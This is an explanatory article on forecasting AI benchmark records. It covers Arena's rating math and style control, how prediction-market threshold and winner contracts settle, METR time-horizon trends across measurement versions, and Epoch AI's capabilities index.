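# Forecasting AI benchmark scores: how fast leaderboard records rise and the odds of passing a threshold within a year

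## Leaderboards, prediction markets and base rates

A benchmark is a fixed test or rating procedure that gives an AI model a score. Most of these models are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The score may come from exam questions, programming tasks or votes by people who compare two answers. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their score on a benchmark. Developers cite leaderboards when they release a model, and researchers use them to track progress. People also bet on them in prediction markets, where they buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, such as an AI model reaching a certain score before the end of the year.

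A threshold contract pays if any model reaches a stated score by a stated date, while a winner contract pays if a named model or company ranks first at a stated time. In early June 2026 Accrue listed threshold contracts for scores of 1,500, 1,550, 1,600 and 1,650 on the text leaderboard of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website where visitors vote on models' answers. All had a deadline of 31 December. The 1,500 contract had already paid. Traders put the chance of reaching 1,550 at 26.5% and 1,600 at 13%.

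These contracts depend only on the top of the table. In late October 2026, Arena's ranking without style control (an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers) listed 418 models. The best had 1,526 points, one in the middle of the table about 1,350, and the last 833. Old models stay on the list for years and developers keep adding small, cheap ones, so the average depends heavily on which models are submitted. A dozen weak releases would lower it even if no existing model had become worse.

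The record score is the highest score any model has reached on a leaderboard up to a given date. It stays flat for weeks or months, then jumps when a company releases a strong model. A forecaster therefore needs the record series, the dated list of models that each set a new record, and little else from the table. According to Arena, the mean score of the top five models on its text leaderboard rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 less than three years later.

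### What the number measures

The simplest score is the percentage of correct answers. MMLU, a widely used test from 2020, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, each with four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that a wide range of abilities produces almost the same result when scores are close to 0% or 100%, so scores near 100% stop being informative. The share of errors a ten-point gain removes also depends on the starting score. A rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's errors, while a rise from 85% to 95% removes two thirds.

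On Arena, a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes from this anonymous stage count towards the ranking. The ratings have no ceiling, because however good the leading model is, a later one can win most of its comparisons against it and so receive a higher rating. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, after 9.2 million votes across 427 models (Arena, 2026).

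A composite index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does so with a statistical model that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and the later GPT-5 a score of 150. The index has no maximum, and in theory a ten-point rise is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When a benchmark reaches saturation, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that they can hardly rise further, Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks to keep the index useful.

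METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a length of time instead. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

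METR (2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019. On such a trend, going from 4 hours to 8 takes as long as going from 8 to 16, so a forecaster should measure the distance to a threshold in doublings rather than hours. The scale has no upper limit in principle, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### What a gap in rating points means

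A score of 1,550 on Arena tells a newcomer nothing until they know what a point is worth. The ratings predict how often one model will beat another. If model A has rating Ra and model B has rating Rb, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

The formula comes from chess, where Arpad Elo used it to rate players. He chose 400 for convenience. According to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), the US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of one player class, and Elo scaled the formula so that a 200-point lead gives roughly a 75% chance of winning (the formula gives 76%).

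If model A leads model B by 50 points, Rb − Ra is −50, and A's expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)) = 1/1.750 = 0.571. People should therefore prefer A in about 57 out of 100 comparisons.

| Lead in rating points | 10^(−lead/400) | Chance that the stronger model wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.944 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 0.750 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 0.562 | 64.0% |

The step between two neighbouring contracts on the ladder thus gives the stronger model a modest edge in any single comparison, since voters would still choose the weaker model 43 times in 100. The step is large compared with the spread among leading models, though. In the late-October table, 51 points separated first place from twenty-fourth.

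In December 2023, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, announced that Arena was switching from the rating method used by chess federations to the Bradley–Terry model. The chess method updates a player's rating after every game, so recent games weigh more. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula but finds the ratings that make all the observed votes, taken together, most probable. The order of the votes no longer matters, which suits models that do not change after release. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, so the 57.1% in the table includes half of the ties.

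The ratings come with a margin of error, which matters for betting. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up of AI rankings in Chinese, put Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 ± 10 in the last week of November, on 4,255 votes, with another Google model second at 1,520. ITHome treats scores within the margin as ties, and a 7-point lead means only a 51% chance of winning a vote. The contracts on the ladder, however, settle on the score Arena publishes, with no allowance for the margin.

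Only differences between Arena ratings have meaning. If Arena added 100 points to every model, its predicted win rates would stay the same. Arena multiplies its fitted values by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings, and calls this purely cosmetic. The scaling doesn't affect the ranking, but it matters for a contract that pays if the top rating reaches 1,550, because a change in the zero point could move the record past that threshold without a new model.

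### What a price says about probability

A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If the event has a 40% chance, the contract is worth 40 cents on average, as explained in *Working with Event Contracts* from Kalshi, a large exchange for such contracts. A trader who believes the chance is 50% expects to gain 10 cents on average by buying at 40 cents, which pushes the price up. A trader who believes it is 30% expects to gain by selling, or by buying the opposite "No" contract, which pushes the price down. The price settles where these pressures balance, and people read it as the traders' collective estimate of the probability.

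At any moment a contract has a bid, the most that any buyer offers, and an ask, the least that any seller will accept. The difference between them is the spread. Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, gives an example with a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40. The site displays the midpoint, 37 cents, and people quote it as "37%", but a buyer who wants the contract at once pays 40 and a seller gets 34. A trader who thinks the true chance is 38% has no reason to take either price, so immediate trades cannot correct errors that fall within the spread. If the spread exceeds 10 cents, Polymarket displays the price of the last trade instead, which may be out of date. This is most likely in markets with few traders, such as the Arena ladder, where traders had exchanged only about $95,000 across all contracts by early June.

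Even when the spread is narrow, a contract's price is only a rough estimate of the event's probability. Fees, the cost of tying up money until the deadline and traders' attitudes to risk all distort it. In a study of Kalshi's trading records, Burgi, Deng and Whelan found the favourite–longshot bias familiar from horse racing, in which cheap contracts on unlikely events give buyers worse returns than expensive contracts on likely ones. A 13-cent contract for a distant threshold may therefore overstate the odds of reaching it.

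Among the sites that publish these probabilities, Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money markets. Kalshi operates under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of futures markets, and Polymarket settles its trades on a blockchain. On Manifold, users bet with a play currency called mana, so they risk only their standing on the site. Metaculus has no trading. Forecasters enter a probability, and the site combines their answers into one figure and scores each forecaster once the question is resolved. A Metaculus figure therefore has no bid, ask or spread. When Metaculus shows 30% and Polymarket 37%, part of the gap may come from the trading mechanism rather than from disagreement about AI.

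### Base rates and the question to answer

Kalshi says its prices reflect collective belief, not historical frequency. To judge a price, a forecaster therefore also needs a base rate, which is how often, or by how much, something happened in comparable past cases. The past cases chosen as comparable are the reference class. For a benchmark, the reference class might be every full year since the leaderboard opened, and the base rate the share of those years in which the record rose by 50 points or more. If that happened in three years out of five, the base rate is 60%.

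The hard part of using a base rate is choosing the reference class, and METR's figures show how much can depend on that choice. The time horizon's doubling time is 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Over one year, these rates multiply the time horizon by about 3.6, 6.9 and 17. In January 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, and a year of growth from there gives about 19, 37 or 93 hours. A 24-hour threshold would look out of reach to a forecaster who used all the data and easy to pass to one who used only recent years.

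Neither estimate is obviously wrong. The long history has more cases, but many come from a period when companies built models differently and spent far less on them. The recent history is more like the present but has only a handful of records. Part of the difference may also come from how progress is measured. When METR enlarged and revised its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the period and most of the models stayed the same.

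The general problem is to estimate how likely a leaderboard's record, currently X, is to reach X + d within a year. On Arena's default table in early December 2026, X is 1,527. If d is 50, the forecaster has to judge whether some company will release a model by December 2027 that wins about 57 of every 100 votes against Gemini 4 Carbon. Forecasting the contracts that close on 31 December 2026 is the same problem with 25 days left instead of a year.

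## Reading the contract: what has to happen for it to pay

The 1,527 points in the example above come from Arena's default table, but the main contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi settle using a different one, so a forecaster should read the rules before estimating anything. Two contracts with almost the same title can start from different values of X and differ on whether a brief peak or a shared first place counts.

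### The table and the view

Arena runs separate leaderboards for text, code, search, images and video, and these contracts use the overall text ranking. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), an odds site's guide to the monthly contracts, notes that the contracts were not affected when OpenAI's newest models entered Arena's coding index in November. The text table has several views, and the one without style control matters most for contracts.

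In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, asked why the small, cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. They suspected that voters reward long, neatly formatted answers, and they added the style of each answer to the Bradley–Terry model as a separate influence on the vote. With length as the only style feature, the adjusted model is

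P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βA − βB + γz)))

z = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (sum of the two lengths)

Here βA and βB are the models' strengths, and γ measures how much voters favour the longer answer, whichever model wrote it. Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) give a z of about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33. The full version has similar terms for the number of headers, bold passages and lists. If a model wins mainly because its answers are long, γ accounts for that advantage and the model's estimated strength is lower.

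With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts. Length had by far the largest effect. Li and colleagues caution that because their analysis is observational, the adjustment can remove some real quality along with style. For example, an answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer and may also be better.

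Arena applies style control by default on the text leaderboard. Its search leaderboard has used unadjusted scores by default since August 2025 because style affects votes differently there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Polymarket has offered contracts on both versions of the text leaderboard. A December 2025 contract settled with style control on, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, but Polymarket's threshold contracts for 2025 and 2026 use scores with style control off.

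In late November 2026, the leading models' scores differed by about ten points between the two views. The table compares Arena's default scores on 22 November with the figures DeFi Rate gave for 24 November, which apparently come from the view with style control off.

| Model | Style control on, 22 November | Style control off, 24 November | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 1,539 | 12 |
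| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 1,528 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | 1,523 | 11 |

Two days of new votes may explain a point or two of the difference. Some of the rest could come from a shift in the whole scale, since Arena fits each view separately. The order of the models can also change. With style control on, Neon tied for third with Meta's Muse Wonder at 1,512 points, whereas DeFi Rate listed Neon alone in third.

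For the open contract on 1,550, the remaining gap depends on the leaderboard view. In the view where the record is 1,527, it has to rise 23 points, so a new model would have to win about 53.3% of its votes against Carbon. In the view where the record is 1,539, it has to rise 11 points, and the new model would need about 51.6%.

Other settings move the numbers even more. In November, the leading model stood at exactly 1,550 ± 13 in an Arena view that excluded ties, against 1,526 ± 10 in the default view. Ties normally pull ratings together because each side gets half a win. If A wins 50 votes, B wins 30 and 20 are ties, A scores 60% with ties counted, worth a lead of about 70 points, and 62.5% without them, worth about 89. The tie-free score would not make the 1,550 contract pay, because its rules point to the overall ranking. Accrue's *Will no company have an AI model hit 1550 on Chatbot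 Arena* reproduces a related contract on which company gets there first. That contract avoids the ambiguity by giving the exact address of the overall table without style control.

### The 2025 contract on a score of 1,500

One Polymarket contract paid Yes if any model reached 1,500 on the leaderboard, with style control unchecked, by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2025. Struct, a site that copies Polymarket's rules and trades, shows about $709,000 of trading in the contract by 748 traders.

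Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and Arena added it to the text leaderboard the same day. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google announced that the model topped the leaderboard with 1,501 points. Anyone who read the contract's title and Google's announcement, but not the rules, would have expected Yes to pay.

In the final trades, Yes cost about 0.1 cents and No 99.9, so traders regarded No as settled. One buyer put up about $5,000 on No to earn $5. Google did not say which leaderboard view its 1,501 score came from, but style control was the default, so the score was probably adjusted. A single score of 1,500 without style control would have been enough for Yes, so the price implies that Gemini 3 Pro's unadjusted score never reached 1,500.

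If so, turning style control off lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score, whereas it raised the Gemini 4 models' scores a year later. A forecaster cannot convert between the views by adding a fixed ten points.

Closing prices are only indirect evidence of a score. Arena publishes the full history of the text leaderboard, with and without style control, as a dataset where readers can look up what either view showed on a given day. The dataset can lag behind the live page, which the contracts settle on. In *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that a model in the site's top ten was missing from the dataset, and an Arena staff member then updated it by hand.

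### "By" a date or "at" a date

A threshold contract normally pays if a high enough score appears at any time before the deadline, while a winner contract normally depends on a single check of the leaderboard. The difference matters because published scores can fall.

Gemini 3 Pro's Arena score fell after Google reported 1,501 in November 2025. On 5 December, after 13,801 votes, Arena's default view listed Google's leading model at 1,491 ± 7. Powerdrill's *Best AI at the End of 2025?* (2025) gave Gemini 3 Pro 1,490 points on 21 December. If Google's figure came from the default view, a contract on reaching 1,500 there by 31 December would have paid in November, while a contract requiring a score of 1,500 at noon on 31 December would have paid nothing.

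The chance that a model reaches a score by a given date is at least as high as the chance that the leader has at least that score on the date itself. To forecast the first, the forecaster needs the record series. To forecast the second, the forecaster also has to estimate how far the leader's score might drift after its release.

Deadlines differ too. The 2026 threshold contracts run until 11:59 p.m. on 31 December. Under Kalshi's *TOPAI* terms, which cover contracts on whether a company will reach first place, the ranking is checked once a day at 10 a.m., and only on days before the stated date. A company would not count if it took the lead at noon and lost it overnight, or if it first took the lead on the stated date.

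### Rounding and ties

Arena prints whole numbers. Under the 2026 rules in Struct's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, a model must reach "at least" the stated score in the Score column. On a plain reading, an underlying 1,549.6 that Arena prints as 1,550 is enough for a 1,550 threshold. The rules don't cover unrounded values, however, so a result that close could be disputed. The margin of error doesn't count, so at the same threshold a score of 1,550 ± 13 would pay and 1,549 ± 3 would not.

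Ties are more complicated because Arena publishes ranks as well as scores. Kalshi's terms use Rank (UB), for upper bound, which is the best rank consistent with the margins of error. It equals one plus the number of models whose score ranges lie entirely above this model's range. In November's default view, the top three models had ranges of 1,516 to 1,536, 1,517 to 1,527 and 1,505 to 1,517. These ranges overlap, so Arena gave all three a Rank (UB) of 1.

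Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the terms for its contracts on named models, breaks a tie in Rank (UB) by the higher Arena score, then by the number of votes, then by the earlier release. The model with the highest score always has a Rank (UB) of 1, because no rival's range can lie entirely above its own. That model therefore wins, and the rank clause has no effect.

The same ranking makes a large difference under Kalshi's *TOPAI* terms, because a tie for first place does not pay. No company would qualify on a table like November's, where Google's best model shared first place with Meta's. Even a tie between two models from the same company does not pay. To win, a model must lead by more than the two margins of error combined, which is more than ten points if each margin is five. Polymarket's nearest equivalent, which Struct also reproduces, pays on a tie for first place, so a forecaster should give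 it a higher probability even though the two questions sound identical.

### New scores and eligible models

A model can settle the contract only once it is on the leaderboard. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena lists a publicly released model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, which can take days. GPT-6 Astra appeared on Arena's coding leaderboard on 5 September 2026 and on the text leaderboard on 11 September. A strong model released on 29 December could easily miss a 31 December deadline.

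Developers can avoid the delay by testing a model anonymously before its release. Arena then publishes a score at launch, marked "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. These scores may be too high, because a developer that tests several versions and releases the one with the best rating is partly selecting for luck, which does not carry over to new votes. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, a reply to a critique of its testing rules, LMArena accepts that this bias exists but argues that it disappears quickly as new votes arrive.

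Polymarket's threshold rules make no exception for preliminary scores, so on a plain reading a lucky first score can settle the contract permanently. The rules don't cover models that are later removed from the leaderboard. Arena's policy (2026) is to remove a model if its developer doesn't release it within two weeks of the score, or if the released version differs from the one Arena tested. A model could therefore hold a score of 1,552 for ten days and then be removed, in which case it would have reached 1,550 but would no longer appear in the table.

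The main question in a winner contract is whether it covers a model or a company. Arena lists versions of one model with different settings as separate entries. Claude Opus 4.6 joined the text leaderboard on 6 February 2026, and a "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers, followed three days later. According to DeFi Rate, Kalshi's February contract paid on the ordinary version and the March to June contracts paid on the thinking one, so someone who bet on "Claude Opus 4.6" in March had to pick the right version. If Arena only renames a model, as it sometimes does, Kalshi's contract follows the new name.

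### If the site goes down or changes

When Arena's site is temporarily unavailable, Polymarket's contracts generally wait for it to return. If the site closes permanently, the rules vary by contract. The 2025 threshold contract would have used another credible source, but the 2026 version resolves to No. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* shows a year-end winner contract that would move to another source, and DeFi Rate reports that Polymarket's monthly December contract would resolve to "Other". A permanent closure within weeks is unlikely, but a forecast for a contract that runs a year or more should include a small probability of one.

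Kalshi ignores any revision that Arena makes after the contract expires. If Kalshi cannot determine the value on the day, its rulebook governs the payout.

Changes to a working site are much more common. Since Kalshi wrote its terms, which still name LMSYS as the source, the leaderboard has moved to a new address and renamed its columns. Arena also revises how it computes scores, and the threshold rules make no exception for a record that results from such a revision.

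### The December 2026 winner contracts

Kalshi and Polymarket both have contracts on which AI will lead the text leaderboard on 31 December, using the view without style control. The contracts differ in other ways, so one can pay when the other doesn't.

| Clause | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer picks | A named model | A company |
| Time of the check | 10 a.m. Eastern Time | Noon Eastern Time |
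| Main criterion | Rank (UB) | Rank column |
| Tiebreakers, in order | Arena score, votes, earlier release | Arena score including unrounded values, alphabetical order of companies |
| Excluded models | None stated | Models marked AutoEval |

The tiebreakers rarely matter because Arena's Rank column usually separates models even when their printed scores are equal. In late October, for example, two models with a printed score of 1,501 held ranks 6 and 7. The platforms could still disagree if two models from different companies shared the top printed score. Polymarket would compare the decimals, while Kalshi, if it read only the printed numbers, would choose the model with more votes, which would favour an older model over a new one.

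Contracts on models and contracts on companies have already settled differently. DeFi Rate reports that in October 2026 all three of Kalshi's listed contracts settled No, while Polymarket paid out on Google. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had joined the text leaderboard on 30 September, and in late October a Google model was first in Arena's table without style control, ten points ahead of Anthropic's best. Kalshi evidently had no contract on that model.

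October 2026 was one of three months, out of the 15 from August 2025 to October 2026, in which all of Kalshi's listings settled No. The other two were July and September 2026, when Polymarket paid out on Anthropic. A forecaster who estimates a 90% chance that Google leads should therefore assign some of that 90% to Google models that Kalshi has not yet listed.

The mismatch also adds risk to a trade that looks riskless. Suppose Yes on Gemini 4 Carbon costs 80 cents on Kalshi and No on Google costs 5 cents on Polymarket. The pair costs 85 cents and pays a dollar if Carbon wins or if Google does not. But if Gemini 4 Neon, another Google model, overtakes Carbon, both contracts lose. The two-hour gap between the checks adds a smaller risk, because Arena could list a new leader in that time.

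### A checklist, filled in for the 1,550 contract

The answers below are for Polymarket's contract on a score of 1,550 by 31 December 2026.

| Check | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which leaderboard, category and view? | Text, overall, style control off |
| Which column? | Score |
| Where does the record stand in that view? | 1,539 on 24 November, apparently |
| "By" or "at" the date? | By: any time up to 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time |
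| What number is enough? | At least 1,550, with no allowance for the margin of error |
| Do preliminary scores count? | No exception in the rules |
| Which models count? | Any model on the leaderboard |
| How late can a new model arrive? | Early enough for Arena to collect its votes and list it |
| What if the site closes for good? | The contract resolves to No |
| What if Arena changes its method? | No exception in the rules |

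## Building the history of record scores

After identifying the number that settles a contract, a forecaster needs to collect its past values. Arena offers the full history of its leaderboards as a dataset, Epoch AI lists each model's ECI with a lower and an upper bound, and METR links to the raw data behind its time horizons. The forecaster has to extract the series of record scores from these sources, and small choices in how to do this can add or remove records.

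### Extracting the records

Two of the 14 subsets in Arena's dataset are for the text leaderboard, and the 1,550 contract uses the one without style control. Each subset has a "latest" split with the current table and a "full" split with every table Arena has published, each with its publication date.

The forecaster takes the rows for the overall category from the full split and finds the highest score on each date. They then go through the dates in order and keep a score only if it beats every earlier one. For each record, they write down the model, date, score and margin of error.

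This series contains the scores as Arena published them at the time, including scores that later fell. The forecaster can build a second series from the latest table alone by sorting the models by the date they appeared and again keeping only the record scores. These scores all come from a single calculation, so a change in Arena's method cannot be mistaken for progress. The first series suits a contract that pays out on a brief peak, and the second is better for measuring how fast models improve.

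### Release date or publication date

A model's score can appear long after its release. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and often takes longer. METR added Gemini 3 Pro on 3 February 2026, 77 days after Google released it. METR also skips some models. In May 2026 it still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so a flat stretch in the record may only mean that METR had not scored the newer models.

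Release dates are better for measuring the trend because they show when developers could build a model of a given strength. Contracts settle on the published score, so a forecast for a deadline also has to allow for the delay between release and publication. The choice of date can change which models count as records. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, two days before OpenAI released GPT-5. Opus 4.1 had a time horizon of 114 minutes, longer than any earlier model's, so it held the record for two days by release date. METR published both models' results on 6 August, with GPT-5 at 138 minutes, so Opus 4.1 never held the record by publication date.

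The table lists the models that set records by publication date in 2025 on version 1.0 of METR's measure. It also gives their values on version 1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026. Values are in minutes, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Published | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 April | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
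| o3 | 16 April | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Grok 4 | 20 July | 109 (48–235) | none |
| GPT-5 | 6 August | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | 173 (81–411) | none |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

If a forecaster uses version 1.1 values where they exist and version 1.0 values elsewhere, the series becomes 60, 121, 109, 214, 173, 320. Grok 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max no longer look like records, so the number of records falls from six to four.

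The intervals are wide enough to cast doubt on some of the records. Grok 4 beat o3 by 15 minutes, but its interval runs from 48 minutes to nearly four hours. A forecaster should keep the intervals in the series, because they affect how much can be concluded from a fitted trend.

### Linking two versions of METR's measure

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also switched to different software for running the tests. On identical tasks, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 under the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR attributes most of the overall change in time horizons to the tasks and to chance, and only a small share to the software.

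The new version did not shift every model by the same proportion. It cut the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public data behind AI forecasts, measured this stretching. Costa took the seven models with values on both versions and fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

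log₂(new time horizon) = α + β × log₂(old time horizon)

Costa found a β of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If β were 1, version 1.1 would multiply every time horizon by the same factor, and growth rates would stay the same.

This changes the date in a forecast. If a forecaster has estimated on version 1.0 that time horizons double every 165 days, they might want to know when the record on version 1.1 will be eight times today's. That takes three doublings, or 495 days if the change of version is ignored. With Costa's slope, the doubling time is 165/1.206, or about 137 days, and the record reaches that level after about 410 days, 12 weeks sooner. The ends of the slope's interval give 356 and 485 days. Uncertainty about the link between versions therefore leaves a range of more than four months,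 without counting uncertainty about the trend.

The estimate of 137 days is close to the 131 that METR obtained directly from version 1.1 for models since 2023, which gives the link some support. Leaving out any one of the seven models gives slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single model is responsible for the stretching. The size of the stretching is much less certain. Costa calculates that seven models are enough to detect a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would require about 31 models. The method also treats the old values as exact, although their intervals are wide.

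A forecaster can use such a line to fill the gaps in the table. The line fitted to the seven pairs that METR published in January has a slope of about 1.26 and puts Grok 4 at about 128 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at about 230, which makes both records again. A real measurement on the new version is better where one exists, and METR added one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in February.

Even values labelled 1.1 come from two different calculations. METR models the chance that an AI model completes a task as

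P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's length in human working time, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026 the fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty on β, which made the curves too flat. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), removing the penalty cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of older models. A forecaster who adds results from April 2026 to a file saved in January is therefore mixing time horizons calculated in two different ways. The correction may explain why Costa, who used values from August, found a smaller slope than the January figures give.

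The published intervals don't account for some choices about how to analyze the results. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but counting only the tasks that METR has kept private gives 7 hours and 11 minutes. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the model's results had improved. This happened because the fitted curve no longer had to account for a few odd failures on easy tasks, so it became steeper. METR finds that estimates based on reasonable choices generally stay within the published intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction.

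Linking is harder when a new benchmark replaces an old one. Costa compared six models on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.976 in logits (log(p/(1−p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%), 1.312 in raw percentages and 1.984 in the logarithms of the percentages. Whether scores on the two tests change at the same rate depends on the scale, so a forecast that joins them should state which scale it uses.

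### What moves Arena's scale

Only differences between Arena ratings have meaning, so the scale needs a fixed reference point. According to an LMArena post on votes from April to July 2025, LMArena gives one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, exactly 1,114 points every time it calculates the table and measures all other models from there.

The anchor keeps tables from different months on one scale, but it also means that changes in Mixtral's results shift every other model's score. If new votes put Mixtral five points lower relative to the other models, its score would stay at 1,114 and theirs would rise by five points. A record of 1,539 would become 1,544 without a new release.

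The link between old and new models is also indirect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Arena, found that Arena had quietly cut traffic to nearly zero for 205 of its 243 public models. A leader from 2023 and a leader from 2026 may never have been compared directly, so the estimated gap between their scores depends on a chain of models in between. Errors add up along that chain, and the margin of error printed beside a single score doesn't show them.

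Arena has logged its method changes since July 2025. These are the main ones that affect the text leaderboard.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Limits on repeated prompts, which remove about 10% of votes, and removal of conversations in which users try to find out which model is answering (under 4%) |
| 23 July 2025 | More weight for comparisons between models that appear rarely, which widens the margins of error |
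| 17 September 2025 | Removal of votes from users with anomalous voting patterns |
| 13 January 2026 | More consistent use of the filters, with larger score changes for models with few votes |
| 12 May 2026 | Votes from "Battles in Direct" begin to count |

The May 2026 change added a new kind of vote. Visitors can chat with one model of their choice without voting, and since March Arena had been turning 10% of these chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. The prompts are longer and harder than usual and include more coding. Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier replies. It added a term for each effect to the rating formula, much as it does for style. It also planned to add votes from March to May retroactively, so old scores could move for a month after the announcement.

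Arena discards skipped votes from these comparisons, so each remaining vote has a winner. Ties pull ratings together, so adding votes without ties probably spreads the ratings out a little and raises the top scores. Arena said only that scores might "shift slightly".

A forecaster can test for such a shift by comparing the last table before a change with one from a few weeks later. The models on both tables are the same, so if their scores have all risen by about the same amount, the scale has moved, and the forecaster should subtract that amount from later records before measuring a trend. If only some scores have moved, the new votes favour certain kinds of model. This happened in 2025, when Arena let visitors continue a conversation after voting. Counting the later votes in each conversation lowered the scores of all Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

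### Settings, tools and computing budget

Arena lists a model's settings as separate entries, so a record goes to the best of several entries for the same model. Claude Opus 5, for example, has "high" and "max" entries, which differ in how much computing the model can use on an answer. Part of the rise in scores may therefore come from using more computing per answer. Arena's coding leaderboard also has separate entries for some OpenAI models running inside Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

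METR uses trials on a small set of practice tasks to choose the software that gives each model tools and manages its steps. Each run has a limit on time and the amount of text the model can produce. Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on each benchmark at any setting. These choices suit a forecaster, since contracts usually depend on the best result, but the record series should still note the setting. If one record comes from a model at its maximum setting and the previous one from a model at its default, the gap between them reflects both a better model and a larger budget.

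### How the ECI joins many short series

The ECI makes one long series out of many short-lived benchmarks by estimating how hard each of them is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A model's capability is its ECI. Each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise above that point as capability increases.

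Two benchmarks in the index have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has one of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, the formula gives

WeirdML: σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.37) = 59%

ARC-AGI: σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.97) = 72%

The calculation also works in reverse, from a score to an estimated ECI. A model tested only on WeirdML that scored 59% would have an estimated ECI of about 150, as would a model tested only on ARC-AGI that scored 72%. Epoch AI can place the two benchmarks on one scale only because other models have been tested on both. It can likewise compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 through a series of benchmarks that each share some models with the next.

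Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using more than one benchmark per model. To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, the range where benchmarks still distinguish strong models from weak ones. The estimate has a 90% interval. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models released since 2023.

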